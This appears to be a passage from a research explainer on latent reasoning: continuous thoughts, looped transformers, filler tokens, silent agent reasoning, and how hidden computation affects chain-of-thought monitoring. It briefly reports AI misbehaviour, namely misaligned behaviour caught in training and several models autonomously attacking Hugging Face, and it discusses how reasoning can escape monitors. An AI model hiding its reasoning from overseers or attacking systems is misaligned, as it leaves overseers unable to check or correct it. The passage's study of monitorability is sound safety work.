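Here hₜ is the output of the last layer and eₜ₊₁ is the input to the next pass. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. Like a written token, it adds a full pass of serial computation, but the result is not limited to the roughly 15 bits that a token can carry.

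Training again begins with written traces. The researchers replace the first step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on, calculating the loss only on the remaining text. The table shows results for GPT-2. In ProsQA, the model must decide which of two invented categories something belongs to, given a list of rules that includes many dead ends.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
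| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Steps deleted gradually | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Hao and colleagues suggest that a continuous thought can hold several possible routes at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. That would explain why Coconut beats written steps on ProsQA. But gradual deletion of written steps did just as well there without continuous thoughts, so most of the gain probably comes from how both methods train the model. On GSM8K, Coconut did better than deletion but still scored almost nine points lower than written steps.

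Coconut also needed the written traces to learn hidden computation. When the researchers trained it without gradually replacing the written steps, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model trained only on answers.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer lengthens the computation behind each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. It has opening layers P, a block R that it repeats, and closing layers C:

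e = P(x),  sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),  p = C(sᵣ)

The state s₀ is random, r is the number of loops, and p gives the probabilities for the next token. P and C have two layers each and R has four, so 32 loops amount to 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues varied r during training so that a user can choose it afterwards. Unlike Coconut, the method needs no previously written reasoning steps.

Extra loops improved the model's results on reasoning tests, up to about the computation that a 50-billion-parameter model would use, but this doesn't mean they replaced written steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more loops brought the same model only marginal gains on arithmetic and left it well behind models that write out their steps.

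Later designs use far fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model Raschka describes, runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without using more memory for parameters, but takes almost twice as much computation. Its developers found that more than two passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. Another design, Mixture-of-Recursions, uses a small router to give difficult tokens more passes.

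Diminishing returns are common in this research. In small looped models, accuracy has grown roughly with the logarithm of total depth, so going from four loops to eight adds about as much accuracy as going from two to four. The relative benefit is larger on tasks that need more reasoning, which makes sense because looping adds computation but no parameters to store facts.

### Tokens with no content

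A model can also gain computation from meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and its answer. This filler is the same for every problem, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, but it does give the network more positions at which to compute. With L layers, n ordinary tokens and N filler tokens, the network computes (n + N) · L vectors instead of n · L, though the longest chain of dependent steps is still only L layers long.

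For the traveller stranded in Denver, a model could add up the Chicago price at one filler position and the Atlanta price at another, and then compare them. But filler can't help with a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to use rows of dots in this way on two algorithmic tasks. This was hard to learn and required very specific training. Without such training, language models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler, but some newer ones do. Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45% of a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems when it answers immediately, and 51% when it first counts to 300. Dots, nonsense Latin and repetitions of the question work about as well.

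The filler numbers more likely help by giving the model extra room for computation than by signaling that a problem deserves care, because Opus 4.5 did equally well when the prompt described them as a distraction meant to help it forget the problem. The gain is still small compared with that from written reasoning, which lets Opus 4.5 solve about 91% of the same problems.

For a network with 12 layers, the longest chain of layers behind the first token of the answer is:

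| Method | Layers in sequence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 12 | – |
| Internalised steps | 12 | Better use of the same layers |
| 300 filler tokens | 12 | Parallel computation |
| All layers looped four times | 48 | Serial computation |
| Six continuous thoughts | 84 | Serial computation |
| 25 written tokens | 312 | Serial computation, with only a token passed on each time |

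Coconut and looping can also be combined with writing, in which case the chain grows with every token as before.

### An agent that writes only when it needs to

These methods are mostly designed to produce a single answer, whereas an agent has to choose one action after another. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapted continuous thoughts to this setting. Before each action, the model chooses whether to write a chain of thought or produce four continuous thoughts. A small added network converts each continuous thought before the model takes it back in as input.

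Nobody can say what those vectors ought to contain, so Jung and colleagues use the next action as the target. They run an ordinary reasoning agent, keep its successful episodes, and put a block of continuous thoughts wherever it had written its reasoning. The new agent then minimises

L(θ, φ) = −Σₜ [ log π(mₜ | sₜ) + log π(aₜ | sₜ, mₜ, zₜ) ]

where sₜ is the history, mₜ the mode, zₜ the continuous thoughts and aₜ the action that the reasoning agent took. φ stands for the parameters of the small added network. The loss has no term for zₜ itself, so the model is free to compute whatever helps it choose the right action.

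In this first stage, the agent uses continuous thoughts on every turn. A second stage teaches it when to write, using reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on

R = 1 + 0.3f for a right answer,  R = −0.3f for a wrong one

where f is the share of turns without written reasoning. If three turns out of four have none, a right answer earns 1.225 and a wrong one −0.225. The agent therefore profits from silence only when it succeeds.

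Jung and colleagues tested search agents on six sets of questions. They also tested whether another model called the right tools with the right arguments. The table gives average accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The ThinkPrune method shortens written reasoning without replacing it.

| Version | Search, 3B model | Search, 7B model | Tool calls, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
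| Original, with written reasoning | 38.2% (154) | 42.7% (236) | 86.1% (760) |
| ThinkPrune | 37.8% (147) | 42.0% (220) | 88.4% (251) |
| Continuous thoughts only | 37.3% (94) | 40.5% (112) | 88.8% (87) |
| Agent chooses the mode | 38.4% (120) | 41.7% (133) | 89.2% (117) |

On tool calls, the agent that wrote no reasoning was more accurate than the original and generated 89% fewer tokens. It was slightly worse on search, where letting it write reasoning on some turns recovered part or all of the loss.

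This is close to an experiment missing from research on agents, in which one agent imitates another's successful actions but not its thoughts. But it doesn't show how much the continuous thoughts contribute. With one continuous thought per block, the final agent scored 40.6% on search with the 7B model and 87.4% on tool calls. Four thoughts raised these scores to 41.7% and 89.2%, and eight made almost no further difference. The comparison didn't include an agent trained to act directly, with no continuous thoughts, which might have done nearly as well. Some of the improvement on tool calls may come simply from training on successful episodes. ThinkPrune's result also shows that much of the original reasoning was unnecessary even as text.

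The 7B agent chose continuous thoughts on 91% of turns in TriviaQA, whose questions usually need a single fact, but on 59% in Bamboogle, which requires combining facts. On most of the question sets, it wrote more on the first turn, when it had to plan its searches, than on later ones. Jung and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, but in Bamboogle the agent wrote most on the second turn.

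If the same pattern held for the cancelled flight, the agent would write a short plan, search without comment, and perhaps write again to compare the totals. The experiments don't show that the pattern holds for long or unfamiliar tasks. The search agents had at most six turns, and in the tool test the model wrote all its calls in one response. Jung and colleagues did not test coding or mathematics. Their agent also learned its silent mode from the actions of an agent that wrote out its reasoning, so its training still involved written reasoning.

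### Robots that train with reasoning and run without it

Robots have a strong practical reason to avoid long traces, since they must keep moving while they think. But in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that writing out the reasoning still helped. They used OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. Before moving the arm, their version writes a plan, the current sub-task, the direction to move, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. The reasoning has to be tied to what the camera shows because a plan in words alone doesn't tell the arm where to go.

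A largely automatic process added these traces to existing robot recordings, so the researchers needed no new demonstrations. On difficult tasks that differed from the training data, the success rate rose by 28 percentage points. People could also see from the trace why the robot had failed, and could correct it in ordinary language. But the robot had to generate about 350 tokens per step, compared with seven for OpenVLA.

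*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) examines three possible explanations for why the reasoning helps. Learning to write it might improve the network's internal representations of the scene, or make the movements easier to learn by breaking the problem into stages. Alternatively, the extra tokens might just give the robot more computation when it acts.

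The results favour the first explanation. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues developed one method that trains a model to produce reasoning before it learns to act, and another that randomly leaves out the reasoning during training. Robots trained with either method can act without writing anything. They did significantly better than robots trained without reasoning, and ran about three times as fast as robots that reasoned in the usual way.

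So a robot trained on reasoning but running without it can outperform one that was never trained on it. The study also found that reading the written reasoning helps the model use what it has learned, so some of the advantage depends on writing. And a robot arm gets a new image after every movement, which lets it correct many errors that an agent working on a long calculation would have to catch on its own.

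### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra may be the most capable model yet to use looping, but the evidence is mostly second-hand. Two days before Astra's release in September 2026, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, in The Information, reported that a new technique had improved the model and would make less of its thinking visible. Hashim explains that the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping, and that the claim came from one anonymous source who knew about the model's development.

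OpenAI has confirmed less. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he didn't deny that the model uses looping. When Hashim asked for details, OpenAI pointed back to that statement. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming that Astra uses looping, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and Pachocki's widely quoted statement doesn't mention looping. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

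*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops. Counting each layer once, Astra is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. If it had half of GPT-4's depth before looping, four loops would give it twice GPT-4's depth, the maximum consistent with Pachocki's statement. But the statement would also be true of a model with no loops. The post also points out that looping carries no hidden state from one token to the next beyond what an ordinary transformer passes on, so Astra would still differ from a network that can think indefinitely without writing.

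OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought at medium effort are substantially shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have both less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning is written in a more compressed style than that of earlier models and contains more unclear phrases, though people can generally understand it. The institute also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task, which would affect agents most.

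### Whether looping explains the shorter chains

*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions the connection between looping and hidden reasoning. In a shorter note, Raschka argues that repeated layers add computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and do not in themselves suppress a chain of thought. A model that makes more passes through its layers may need to write less, but so may a larger model. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), which translated the longer article, Raschka's explanation is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar performance, but people don't take this as evidence that Sol is hiding its reasoning.

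This is a good argument against treating short chains as proof of looping, though looping could still be one of the causes. Pachocki expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and the link between better text prediction and stronger performance without written steps supports his view. But even a modest change in depth could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's time horizon without chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase the time horizon about sixfold.

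That estimate comes from comparing open models that also differ in other ways, and repeating existing layers probably helps less than adding new ones. OpenAI could test the explanation by training models that differ only in their number of loops and comparing how much they write.

People outside OpenAI also don't know whether Astra could benefit from more loops than it uses now. Greenblatt points out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a loop setting that OpenAI keeps low but could easily raise. Such a setting is possible, since Geiping and colleagues' model can run 64 loops, twice its training average. Nanbeige's developers, however, gained little from using more than two.

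Astra still benefits from a longer written chain of thought on hard problems. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, it does far better at maximum reasoning effort than with none. Hidden computation has reduced how much Astra needs to write, and in some tasks it may need to write nothing.

### Why people want reasoning to stay readable

People can read written reasoning, which makes it valuable whether or not it improves performance. If the agent in Denver writes that Chicago comes to $160 and is over the limit, the traveller can check the sum before the agent books, but she couldn't do that if it used four continuous thoughts instead. The final booking shows her what the agent chose, but not whether it chose for the right reason or would do so again.

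Developers use the chain of thought in a similar way. According to Hashim, OpenAI has said that monitoring it helped catch misaligned behaviour while training a model in 2025. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

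In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a chain of thought works. Standard transformers have to put their reasoning into text on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of that text even when told to. Latent reasoning threatens the first condition. He lists other threats, including a gradual drift away from legible English and training that rewards a chain for how it looks. Keeping a model's depth low therefore wouldn't be enough by itself to keep its reasoning readable.

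Both sides of the dispute over Astra agreed on much of this a year earlier. Pachocki and Greenblatt co-authored the 2025 paper with Korbak and many others. According to TNW, the paper recommended that developers evaluate how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding what to train and release. Some critics quoted by Kahn worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They fear that if looping sells, other companies may copy it and use more of it, until people can no longer follow the reasoning at all.

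The case for readability weakens if the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The chess model, for example, contradicted its own analysis, and a short chain can leave out what a reader needs. But when a task requires more serial steps than the network can do internally, at least some intermediate results have to pass through the text. Hidden depth therefore matters to people who care about monitoring, even if they don't treat every trace as an accurate explanation of the model's reasoning.

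Researchers disagree about how much hidden depth is acceptable. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through readable words. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks this limit is far too generous. Experts on circuit complexity have told him that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low. If doubling a model's layers does raise its time horizon without chain of thought several times over, Irving's stricter view is the safer guide.

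The number of tokens saved by omitting written reasoning also depends on the task. Jung and colleagues' search agents saved at most about half of their tokens, while the tool-calling model saved nearly 90%. Even so, Jung and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning or additional logs when an agent's mistakes could be serious.
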